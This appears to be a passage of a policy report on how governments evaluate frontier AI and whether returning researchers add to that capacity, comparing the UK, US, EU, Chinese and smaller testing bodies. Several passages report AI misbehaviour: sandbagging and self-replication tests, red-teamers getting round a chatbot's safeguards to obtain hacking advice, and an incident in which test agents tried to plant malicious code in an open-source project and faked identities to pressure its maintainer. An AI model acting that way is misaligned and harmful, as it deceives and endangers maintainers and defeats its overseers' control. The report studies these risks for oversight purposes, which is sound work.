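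The investigations and the Chinese programs also work together. A frightened scientist still needs a job and a laboratory to go to, and the programs can provide both. A particular return may then have no single cause, because the scientist might have stayed if either had been missing.

### Telling push from pull

Scientists escaping hostility can move to Toronto or Singapore, while Chinese research money draws people only to China, so where they go is a clue to why they left. The shares and totals in Xie and colleagues' study imply that yearly moves to China and Hong Kong rose from about 430 in 2010 to about 1,760 in 2021, while moves to all other countries rose from about 470 to 870. The faster growth in moves to China and Hong Kong suggests that, over the decade, scientists were mainly drawn to China rather than driven out. But people who feel unwelcome abroad may also prefer to go home,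 so this evidence isn't decisive.

A better test would follow Chinese scientists in countries that had no campaign like the China Initiative, such as Germany. If their moves to China accelerated after 2018 as much as moves from the United States did, the cause was in China. Chinese funding agencies could answer much of the question by releasing the records of their youth awards. The terms of these awards hardly changed between 2016 and 2026, so a rise in applications from the United States relative to Europe after 2018 would suggest that conditions in the United States drove scientists out. Researchers could also compare scientists whom NIH investigated with similar colleagues in the same department, although NIH may have investigated too few to give a clear answer.

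None of these studies isolates AI researchers. Jia and colleagues studied life scientists, and Flynn and colleagues' main estimates pool computing with ten other fields. Xie and colleagues combine computer science with all of engineering, where moves to China rose from 196 in 2018 to 298 in 2021. Growth in that group sped up slightly, from about 12 per cent a year before 2018 to 15 per cent after, but an extra hundred people a year is small across all of engineering. In the record of individual AI researchers, 87 of 100 were still at American institutions six years later. That record covers most of the years of the Initiative but has no comparison group.

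AI researchers' exposure to the investigations also depended on their employer. Engineering and computer science faculty were among the most likely to want to avoid federal grants, which Xie and colleagues attribute to their greater fear of doing research at all. Company researchers had much less to fear because they seldom need federal grants. The visa changes of 2025 and 2026 affect companies too. A leading AI company can afford a $100,000 fee for someone it badly wants, but a university hiring a postdoc usually cannot, and the companies recruit many of their researchers from university laboratories.

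## What does a government need to evaluate frontier AI, and which governments have it?

A country can have thousands of AI researchers and a government that cannot test new models. Most of the researchers work for universities and companies, and the companies decide who gets access to a model before its release. More experts will help a government test models only if a shortage of experts is what stops it.

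Much of what the public knows about government testing comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. It had tested more than 30 advanced models by July 2026, when the UK's science department, DSIT (2026), published its annual report.

### One test, from access to action

Suppose a company plans to release a model in a month, and a government institute wants to know whether criminals could use it to break into computer networks. The institute first needs access to the model. The customer version normally refuses to write attack code, so if it fails a hacking test, the testers can't tell whether it couldn't do the task or refused to. They would rather test a version without the refusal training, which only the company can provide. They can still use the customer version to test how well the refusals hold, which also matters because people will try to get around them.

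No institute can test every ability of an AI model, so its staff must choose the ones that could do the most harm. The AI Security Institute's research areas include cyber attacks, influence over people's opinions, and the ability of AI systems to copy themselves or evade human control. Choosing well takes knowledge from outside AI, such as a weapons chemist's knowledge of which step in making a nerve agent defeats most amateurs. In the United States, the data company Scale AI has built a chemistry test, DualChem, to help government agencies judge the risk of models in that field, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

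For each ability, the staff write tasks whose results a computer or an expert can check, such as copying a particular file from a simulated company network. They give the model the tools a human attacker would have and let it attempt the task. AISI has written Inspect, free software for running such tests, which several other national institutes and independent testers now use (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

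Testers must run each task many times, because a model that fails once may succeed on the next attempt. If it fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence, 1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 failures in a row. A low rate may still be dangerous, because an attacker can also try again. A model that succeeds in 5 per cent of independent attempts has a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, and is almost certain to succeed at least once in a hundred.

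Computing power also directly affects evaluation results. Testers usually limit how long a model may work on a task. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) raised those limits, models solved harder tasks, and the field's apparent rate of progress changed. AISI warned in July 2026 that lower-budget tests may understate cyber risk and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

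Testing one model for one kind of danger, with 100 tasks, 20 attempts per task and an illustrative $50 per attempt, costs $100,000. If the staff let the model work ten times as long, the test costs about $1 million.

A model may also do badly on purpose, known as sandbagging, if it has learned to recognize a test and has some reason to look harmless. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for sandbagging and other abilities a model would need to escape human control. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

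A model's score means little until testers compare it with what people can do. They can time professionals on the same tasks, or give beginners a difficult job and compare those using the model with those using only a search engine. Reliably detecting a rise in beginners' success rate from 20 to 40 per cent requires about 80 people in each group, and recruiting and supervising them could easily take longer than the month before release.

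AISI also measures safeguards by how much effort its experts need to get around them. For certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much effort as another released six months earlier. Even so, AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

The testers then have to report the results to people who can use them. The company needs technical detail soon enough to fix flaws before release, and ministers need a judgement they can understand. The public may have to be given less detail, because a full account of how a model helped with a cyber attack could help the next attacker. In Britain, the findings go to AI companies, national security officials and foreign governments, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. AISI's broader conclusions also reach the public. It has said that current safety methods have "significant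 limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Finally, someone has to act on the test results. If they show that the model is a capable hacker, the company may strengthen its safeguards or delay the release, or it may disagree with the testers and release the model anyway. The government can then only object unless it has the legal power to order changes or keep the model off the market.

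### What a larger talent pool can supply

Besides people, access, computing power and legal authority, a government needs good security to run such tests.

| Need | What the government uses it for | Can more AI researchers at home supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff | Designing tests, running them, judging the results | Largely, if the government can pay and vet them |
| Access to models | Testing before release and without refusals | No, except that anyone can test openly released models |
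| Computing power | Long and repeated test runs | No, though good engineers waste less of it |
| Security | Protecting unreleased models and containing risky tests | Partly, since engineers can build the systems but not grant clearances |
| Legal authority | Demanding access and ordering changes | No |

The number of AI researchers in a country is only a rough guide to whether its government can staff an evaluation institute. An institute also needs specialists in computer security, biology and chemistry, and must persuade them to accept civil service pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has attracted top technical people despite paying less than private companies. Whether such recruits include returnees is a separate question.

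The need for security became obvious in the summer of 2026. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that, during routine testing by AISI, agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into an outside open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. An institute that tests hacking agents has to isolate them, monitor them and be able to stop them. It also has to keep its test questions secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training will score better than it should.

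Of the things a government needs to evaluate frontier AI, access to the models is the one that expertise helps with least. Bloomberg reported that the US government temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national in 2026. If South Korea brought home one of its citizens who had helped train an American model, that engineer would have no way to examine the next one while such a rule was in force.

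Openly released models are an exception. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), any government with staff and computers can test the model and remove its refusals. The AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models this way, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their cyber abilities matched those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

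A government that can test only open models therefore learns about a new ability perhaps half a year after it appears in closed ones. The results can still help officials decide how to protect hospitals or power grids. Staff and computing power are the main limits on testing open models, so a country with many AI researchers has an advantage. By then, however, the government can no longer stop the release, because copies of the model are already widely available.

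### The United Kingdom has the staff but no legal power

Among public testing bodies whose resources are well known, Britain's AISI is the strongest. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to a public computing program worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for it (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). In December 2025 the government said AISI's testing team was the largest of any state-backed AI body (UK government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, 2025).

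The institute's record suggests the money has bought real ability to test models. DSIT credits it with access agreements with the major frontier developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities before models went on sale. Developers seem to find this testing useful, since skilled outsiders can catch embarrassing flaws for free.

But AISI has no legal power to make anyone share a model, and in September 2026 it lost access to new models for reasons unrelated to its competence. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI, the second time in a month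 that it had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

The Trump administration reversed the request 17 days after it became public, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. A hundred more experts would not have restored AISI's access to the models any sooner. But the expertise AISI already had may have helped win the reversal, because the companies and Washington also lose when a good tester can't examine a model. Nobody outside the talks can say how much this mattered.

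Britain could pass a law making access a condition of selling a model there, and its AI minister has promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The law would be harder to enforce before release, when the model exists only on servers in the United States and the American government objects to sharing it. A company facing conflicting demands from the two governments would probably obey its own.

### The United States has the companies but a small testing center

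The American counterpart, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. If each employee costs $250,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISSI's actual headcount is unknown.

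The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now acting director. Former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. The White House planned to move three senior CAISI officials to its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information.

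Some critics fear that political staff will soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think officials closer to the president will get more money and attention. Both could be right, because a center can gain influence inside the government while the public learns less from it.

The public is already learning less about U.S. government tests of AI models. CAISSI published a test of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, but by August 2026 members of Congress were asking why it had stopped releasing its reports. That month the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but kept it private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Associated Press contrasts this with car safety, where federal researchers crash-test vehicles, publish the data and set binding national standards.

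On paper, then, the American government looks much weaker than the British one, but it has the advantage that several of the leading developers are American companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration has been deciding which firms may use these developers' new models. Anthropic appears to have complied with the request about AISI, although no statute gives CAISI the power to demand a model. The budget may also understate what the government can do, because the intelligence agencies and the Energy Department's weapons laboratories employ experts in code-breaking and nuclear physics and can test models in secret.

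More staff would help CAISI, if it could pay them. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The United States already has a large share of the world's leading AI researchers, so a national shortage cannot explain the center's small size.

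### The European Union has the law, and perhaps not the staff

In his 2026 speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan used the example to praise AISI, but it fits the European Union better, because the EU now has an AI law and Britain does not.

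Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission, through its AI Office, examine general-purpose models sold in Europe. The Commission can ask a company for documents. If these don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 of the Act lets it test the model. For these tests, it can demand access through the company's ordinary interface or other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model.

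A company that refuses to cooperate can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion, and €15 million, or 15 per cent of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. Voluntary agreements give companies a much weaker reason to cooperate.

The law covers only models that companies place on the European market, so a developer can withhold a model from Europe, or use it only inside the company and argue that the Commission has no power over it yet. Voluntary agreements often let AISI see models before release.

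It is unclear whether the Commission has hired enough people to use its powers. In 2025 it said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy officials, who also had to handle the rest of the Act. It is unknown how many of them could design and run a test of dangerous abilities, or how many staff the Office has in late 2026. The Office also has many models to test. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that more than 30 models had passed that threshold.

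The Commission doesn't seem to have expected to do all the work itself. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it monitor dangers such as cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. That is less than two months of AISI's budget for research and testing. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can warn the Commission about a risky model, and for outside experts who can test models on its behalf.

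The AI Office is thus the clearest case where more skilled people could change what a government is able to do. Its legal right to examine a model is of little use unless its staff can decide what to ask for and tell whether the company's answer is complete. Otherwise, a company could hand over exactly what the Commission requested without revealing anything important. But a bigger pool of European researchers would help only if the Commission could hire from it. The Commission normally recruits contract staff from among EU citizens and pays them on fixed scales far below salaries at AI companies.

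A small staff could be reasonable for the Commission, since most enforcement of EU law relies on paperwork and it may need to run its own tests only when a company's documents look wrong. The threat of a test and a large fine could make companies more careful even if the Commission never runs one. But this works only while companies believe the threat, and a company with hundreds of experts can probably guess how many the Commission has.

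### China tests models, but mostly for their content

China has no single equivalent of AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes, links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a state telecommunications research academy. It is better understood as a way to represent Chinese AI safety research abroad than as a laboratory with its own testers. Its budget and number of technical staff are unknown.

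The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has published evaluations similar to AISI's. In July 2025 it reported on leading models' abilities in areas including cyber attacks, biological and chemical knowledge, deception and self-replication. It found that no model had crossed its "red lines", though some had reached a middle zone that called for stronger safeguards. Nothing public indicates that the results could have stopped a model's release.

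The Chinese state has that power but has used it mainly to control what models say. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to submit a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a technical standard from that year, companies were to test their models on at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. Many of the listed risks concern political content or discrimination, so a model could easily pass and still be very good at hacking.

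Access to frontier models is a smaller problem for the Chinese government than for the UK or the EU. China's leading developers are domestic companies, and the government already restricts some of their researchers' travel. A company would find it hard to refuse if officials wanted an unreleased model. It is unclear whether officials ask for such models, or whether anyone in the state tests them for dangerous abilities. If nobody does, a shortage of qualified people is unlikely to be the reason, because China has many AI researchers.

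### The smaller institutes

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up organizations like AISI, often with British help. The table compares the larger bodies with five smaller ones. Many of the figures are unknown, and some of the others are old.

| Body | Technical staff | Budget | Published tests | Access to developers | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 (2026) | £66 million a year, with £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Regular, including its trends report of December 2025 | Voluntary, interrupted in September 2026 | None (November 2026) |
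| US CAISSI | Unknown | $10 million a year (November 2026) | Stopped by August 2026 | Voluntary | None of its own, but the White House has influence |
| EU AI Office | Unknown; over 125 staff of all kinds (2025) | Unknown; €9 million for outside help (2025) | Took part in joint tests (2025) | Can demand it since August 2026 | Orders and fines since August 2026 |
| China's network | Unknown | Unknown | Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) | Unknown for unreleased models | Registration of public services since 2023 |
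| Singapore | Unknown | S$50 million for the host center (2022) | Joint tests (2025) | Voluntary | No general AI law (2025) |
| Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Joint tests (2025) | Voluntary | 2025 law has no penalties |
| South Korea | Unknown; planned about 30 staff (2024) | Unknown | Joint tests (2025) | Unknown | Law since January 2026, with small fines |
| Canada | Unknown | C$50 million over five years (2024) | Joint tests (2025) | Unknown | No general AI law (2025) |
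| India | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No general AI law (2025) |

Canada's C$50 million comes to C$10 million a year, less than the American center receives. Singapore placed its institute in an existing university center at Nanyang Technological University instead of building a new agency. India announced its institute in January 2025 as a network of universities and other partners. Such arrangements cost little and let a government borrow academics, but professors who test models part-time are seldom free in the week before a company releases a model.

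South Korea has an AI law but little leverage over developers. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of the largest models and lets the science ministry order corrections. The maximum fine is 30 million won, which a foreign developer would hardly notice. The ministry plans to offer each AI expert it brings home a package worth about that much per week.

### Could somebody else do the testing?

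A government that cannot hire enough testers can pay outside testers, require companies to do so, or share the work with allies. Even AISI has used outside help. In 2025 it sought a contractor to help study cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to the procurement notice *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*.

The best-known private tester is METR, a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California. It times skilled people on software tasks, gives the same tasks to models, and reports how long a task takes people when a model can complete it half the time. Governments and companies now use this measure to discuss how quickly AI is improving. METR can hire without civil service rules, and it works close to the companies whose models it tests. A small state could rely on METR's published results and spend its money on hospitals and power grids.

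Another argument for private testing is its independence from politics. When CAISI stopped publishing, the US government could not order METR to do the same. A company with customers in many countries may also prefer one respected private tester to a dozen national institutes asking similar questions at the same time.

However, private testers, like AISI, depend on the companies for access, and they have less influence if a company refuses. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5. OpenAI may have wanted only to protect confidential information, but readers can't check what its staff might have removed. Private testers also usually lack the secret intelligence that would tell them which weapon or network an enemy is trying to attack, and they cannot give anyone orders.

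Money can also weaken a tester's independence. A company that pays its own examiner can choose a lenient one next time, a problem familiar from financial auditing. METR has said that it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free access and computing credits. Scale AI is more closely tied to a developer. Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025, and Scale later built the chemistry test for American agencies. That test may be excellent, but a government without its own chemists and engineers could not check.

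State bodies also have ties to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will look for biological threats, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. AISI signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also tests. Governments accept these arrangements because the companies have the models and the computing power, and a tester that refused all help would see less.

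Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain to build a private testing industry around AISI. The institute would maintain Inspect as a common tool and help set standards for testers of critical systems, and the national accreditation service could certify firms that met them. This would spread the work well beyond 100 people. They also warn that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff. That is a real danger, because judging a testing firm requires the same experts as testing a model.

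Laws can also require companies to undergo outside examination. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to using independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions. A company can't refuse a required audit, but it may still choose the auditor and decide how much to show. Regulators would need their own experts to notice a weak audit, though far fewer than they'd need to test every model.

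Joint testing lets governments share costs. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 a larger group, led by Singapore and including Japan, South Korea, Canada and the EU, tested two openly released models in ten languages, including Malay and Telugu. Few institutes could have found enough skilled speakers of all ten on their own. Britain and Germany also agreed in June 2026 to work together on the safety of advanced AI.

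But partners can share only what at least one of them can get. If Germany or Canada relied on AISI for early findings about American models, the White House request of September 2026 would have cut them off too. Joint tests of open models avoid this problem because every partner can download the model. Countries with good researchers but no frontier developers probably have the most to gain from these tests.

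EU law lets the Commission combine private skill with public authority by appointing an outside expert to test a model under the Commission's own legal right of access. The expert would not need the company's permission, so a group like METR could examine a model that the developer would rather not share. The Commission would still need enough staff to choose the expert, define the task and defend the findings against the company's lawyers. It would need far fewer than AISI's hundred technical staff, but they would have to be very good, and they are the people AI companies most want to hire.

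## Do returning researchers add to a government's ability to oversee AI?

Returnees could fill some of these jobs, and they could also help from outside government. A returning AI researcher might add to oversight capacity in four ways:

- A public testing body hires the returnee to examine models.
- The returnee advises ministers and regulators while working at a university or laboratory.
- The returnee trains students, and the government hires some of them.
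- The returnee helps build models at home, and the government inspects them under its own laws.

Nobody seems to have measured any of these. Testing bodies don't publish how many of their evaluators came back from abroad, let alone how many came because of a state program. Most of the evidence comes from the careers of a few prominent people in China and from how Britain staffed its AI Security Institute (AISI) without a repatriation program.

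### Five careers

Five of the best-known people in Chinese AI governance studied or worked in the United States first.

| | In the United States | Move to China | Role in AI governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Professor at Princeton | 2004, to Tsinghua University | Convenes international talks on AI risk |
| Xue Lan | Doctorate at Carnegie Mellon | 1996, to Tsinghua | Advises the central government on policy |
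| Zhang Ya-Qin | Doctorate at George Washington University | 1999, to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory | Senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report |
| Zhu Songchun | Doctorate at Harvard, professor at UCLA | 2020, to Peking University | Sits on China's top political advisory body |
| Zhou Bowen | Doctorate at the University of Colorado, then IBM | 2017, to the retailer JD.com | Directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory |

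Yao, Xue and Zhang moved before the Thousand Talents Program began in 2008, so it cannot have brought them. Zhou moved to a company job. Any of the four may have received public money that nobody has reported, or won an award after arriving, but an award to someone already living in Beijing did not bring them there. Yao is a returnee only in a loose sense, because he grew up in Taiwan and took his first degree there.

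Zhu is the only one with a reported link to a talent program. Tatlow reported in *How the U.S. Funded China's AI Ambitions* (2023) that he joined a Communist Party "talent plan" and set up a second institute near Wuhan while the Pentagon was still funding his research at UCLA. If so, the plan first gave China part of his time while he lived in Los Angeles, an arrangement like the short-term contracts that later worried American investigators.

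Zhu seems to have moved for something much larger than an award. When a friend from his Harvard days told him that going back could help China dominate AI, Zhu answered that China was giving him "resources that I could never get in the United States", by the friend's account in The Guardian's *'I have to do it'* (2025). Peking University was then planning a new AI institute with the Beijing city government and the central government, as the South China Morning Post reported in September 2020, and Zhu became its director. The state brought Zhu home by building him an institute, which no government could do for several hundred people.

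### Advice from returnees

These five serve the Chinese state mostly as advisers. Xue is the closest to policy. According to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), he chaired the science ministry's advisory body that published ethical norms for AI in 2021, including a call to keep AI under human control at all times. He also advises the State Council, China's cabinet.

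Yao's influence comes from his standing as a scientist. He is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xi Jinping has written him a public letter of praise. He helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists sign joint warnings. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, he said that if people did nothing about advanced AI, "we are going to be eliminated."

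Such advice has plausibly had some effect. In April 2025 the Communist Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think that Yao, Xue and their allies may be influencing China's leaders. But they write that the government probably backed the group mainly to take part in international discussions, and that the government's immediate priority is economic growth. They do not trace any decision to a specific adviser.

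Returnees also differ in the advice they give. Zhu joined the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, the national advisory body, in 2023, and proposed that China treat AI with the urgency of a nuclear weapons program. In a speech that CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the race as a struggle to control the narrative as well as a technological contest. His return has given the state an expert who wants it to move faster and to pursue a different kind of AI from the large language models that companies build. His advice may help officials understand the technology, but it does little to help them test AI systems.

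Advice is also the kind of help that least requires researchers to move. Tsinghua University's *Academic Members* lists Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, alongside Yao and Zhang as academic members of Xue's governance institute. Yoshua Bengio, who lives in Canada, advises the British institute and led the International AI Safety Report, for which Zhang was a senior adviser. A government that mainly wants good advice can invite people for a few days or read what they write. Returnees may still have an advantage in China, where officials probably trust a Tsinghua dean more than a visitor and much of the discussion is private.

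### Returnees who test models

Of the five, only Zhou runs an organization that tests models. His Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization, on the 2025 evaluations of dangerous abilities and on a framework for managing the risks. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory used Inspect, the testing software that AISI wrote. Anyone in Shanghai can download Inspect, so these evaluation methods reached China without anybody moving there.

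Zhou's case is the closest to a documented example of a returnee adding to a state's testing ability, but a company brought him back, and he had been in China for several years before he took over the laboratory in 2024. What his experience abroad contributed to the tests is also unclear, since home-trained scientists can direct such work too. Zeng Yi, for example, earned his doctorate in Beijing and leads the city's institute for AI safety and governance, which Singer and colleagues say appears to evaluate Chinese models.

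The China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that includes Yao, Xue and Zhou, has no staff or budget of its own and leaves testing to its members. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the eight members listed when the association launched included Peking University but not the institute built for Zhu.

Chinese law may explain why returnees tend to advise the state instead of working for it. It reserves civil service posts for Chinese citizens and does not recognize dual nationality. A scientist who became an American citizen while working abroad can run a university institute in Beijing but cannot join a ministry without giving up American citizenship. Yao gave his up in 2016, when he was already a dean at Tsinghua, according to Hannas and colleagues. Tsinghua University's *Research Team* lists Zhang as a foreign member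 of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a category for people who are not Chinese citizens.

### Students and domestic models

Returnees may do more for oversight by training people than by advising. Yao set up the Yao Class, one of China's best undergraduate programs in computer science. Singer and colleagues describe it as a feeder for leading AI start-ups and research institutions, but mention no graduates who went on to test models for the government. Some probably work at the Shanghai laboratory or similar places, but that is a guess. Chinese start-ups can offer a chief scientist millions of dollars, so most of the best students will go to companies.

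The teaching need not benefit the home government, either. About 80 per cent of the students in Tsinghua's Schwarzman Scholars master's program, where Xue is dean, come from outside China. Teaching them may do a lot for mutual understanding, but most will work for, or regulate, other countries' AI companies.

The argument for the fourth route, building models at home, is that a government has legal power over domestic companies. When a company trains a model in Beijing, Chinese officials can summon its managers, ask for its training records and stop the release. British testers have no such power over an American company, and AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Returnees who help create a domestic developer therefore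 extend what their government could inspect. Moonshot AI, which Yang Zhilin founded after returning from the United States, is a plausible example.

The state still has to use that power, and China has relied on voluntary commitments to address dangerous AI capabilities, despite having domestic developers and powerful regulators. In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. DeepSeek was not among the companies that renewed and slightly expanded them the following summer, and there is no sign that the government objected. AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed an earlier international pledge at the Seoul summit had fulfilled it.

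Many of China's best models are openly released, so a tester in London can examine them as easily as one in Beijing. A returnee who helps build an open model therefore adds to every government's ability to study it, not just the home government's. The developer's location gives one government an advantage only when the company keeps the weights private.

### How many leaders have worked abroad?

Counting the people on a published list is a fairer test than picking five well-known returnees. AI Frontiers names seven leaders of the Chinese association: Yao, Xue, Zhou, Zeng, the diplomat Fu Ying, Wei Kai of the state telecommunications research academy, and Xu Wei of Tsinghua. At least four of them (Yao, Xue, Zhou and Xu) earned doctorates in the United States. Fu took a master's degree in England and later served there as ambassador. Zeng and Wei seem to have made their careers in China.

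In the first half of 2026, the *About* page of Britain's AI Security Institute named five leaders, at least three of whom had studied or worked in the United States. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had both worked at OpenAI, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had a doctorate from Columbia University. But Irving is American and Leung is from New Zealand, so Britain gained them through immigration. Of the three, only Summerfield fits the definition of a returnee. He went back to a university career in Britain and had been at Oxford for years before the institute existed.

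A count like this doesn't make sense for the European Union, because nearly everyone who moves to Brussels to work for the Commission is already working abroad. Lucilla Sioli, the first director of the EU's AI Office, is an Italian with a doctorate from the University of Southampton. She trained outside Italy but inside the EU, because Britain was still a member at the time.

At least four of the seven Chinese leaders on these lists have American doctorates, while about one in six Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors in China returned with a foreign degree. This gap is weak evidence about what returnees contribute to governance. Yao and Xue left when China offered few good doctorates, so a list of senior people would contain more returnees than a list of young authors in any case. We also learn little from leaders' careers about the people who write and run the tests.

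The lists change quickly too. Xue, Zeng and Yao were still among the association's leaders in July, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but the British list is already out of date. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser and tech founder, became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Irving has left the chief scientist's post, and Leung left her own post at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). A count of the new leadership would give a different result, although the institute's testing ability presumably changed much less.

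### How Britain hired its testers

AISI drew its staff from intelligence agencies, universities and AI companies. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who joined from Harvard instead of taking a job in San Francisco, leads the team that attacks models' safeguards. His team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking advice, according to The Star.

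The institute could hire people like Davies because the government changed how it recruits. British civil service jobs must normally go to the winner of a fair and open competition. AI companies usually take about a week from application to first day, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). In 2024 AISI asked the Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, for help. The Commission can legally exempt appointments when the needs of the service justify it, and it agreed to approve whole classes of jobs in advance. AISI could then hire a limited number of specialists without a competition for each one, provided it gave them several technical and behavioural interviews and reported what it had done. The Commission later raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

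Britain also widened its hiring pool. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Its other jobs follow the ordinary civil service rules, which favour British and Commonwealth citizens and people already settled in the country.

The third change was pay. Technical staff get a "technical talent allowance" on top of a base salary. The AI Security Institute's recent advertisement *Sub Team Lead* offered £105,000 to £145,000 in total, and £145,000 (about $195,000) is the most that anyone below the senior leadership can earn. That is high for the British government but low for an AI company. Many staff have turned down offers worth millions of dollars, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty".

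Britain did all this in about three years without a scheme to bring British researchers home. It seems to have succeeded because of fast hiring, openness to foreigners, interesting work and enough money to make the sacrifice bearable. London also already had Google DeepMind and several strong universities, and the same methods might work less well in a capital without them.

### What keeps returnees out of testing bodies

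The pay gap is the most obvious obstacle, and it is larger than the difference in salaries. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his shares after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were talking of $900 billion, more than 200 times as much. Few evaluators give up that much, but a researcher who leaves an AI company for government may lose shares worth more than a decade of public salary. A typical repatriation award would make little difference to that decision.

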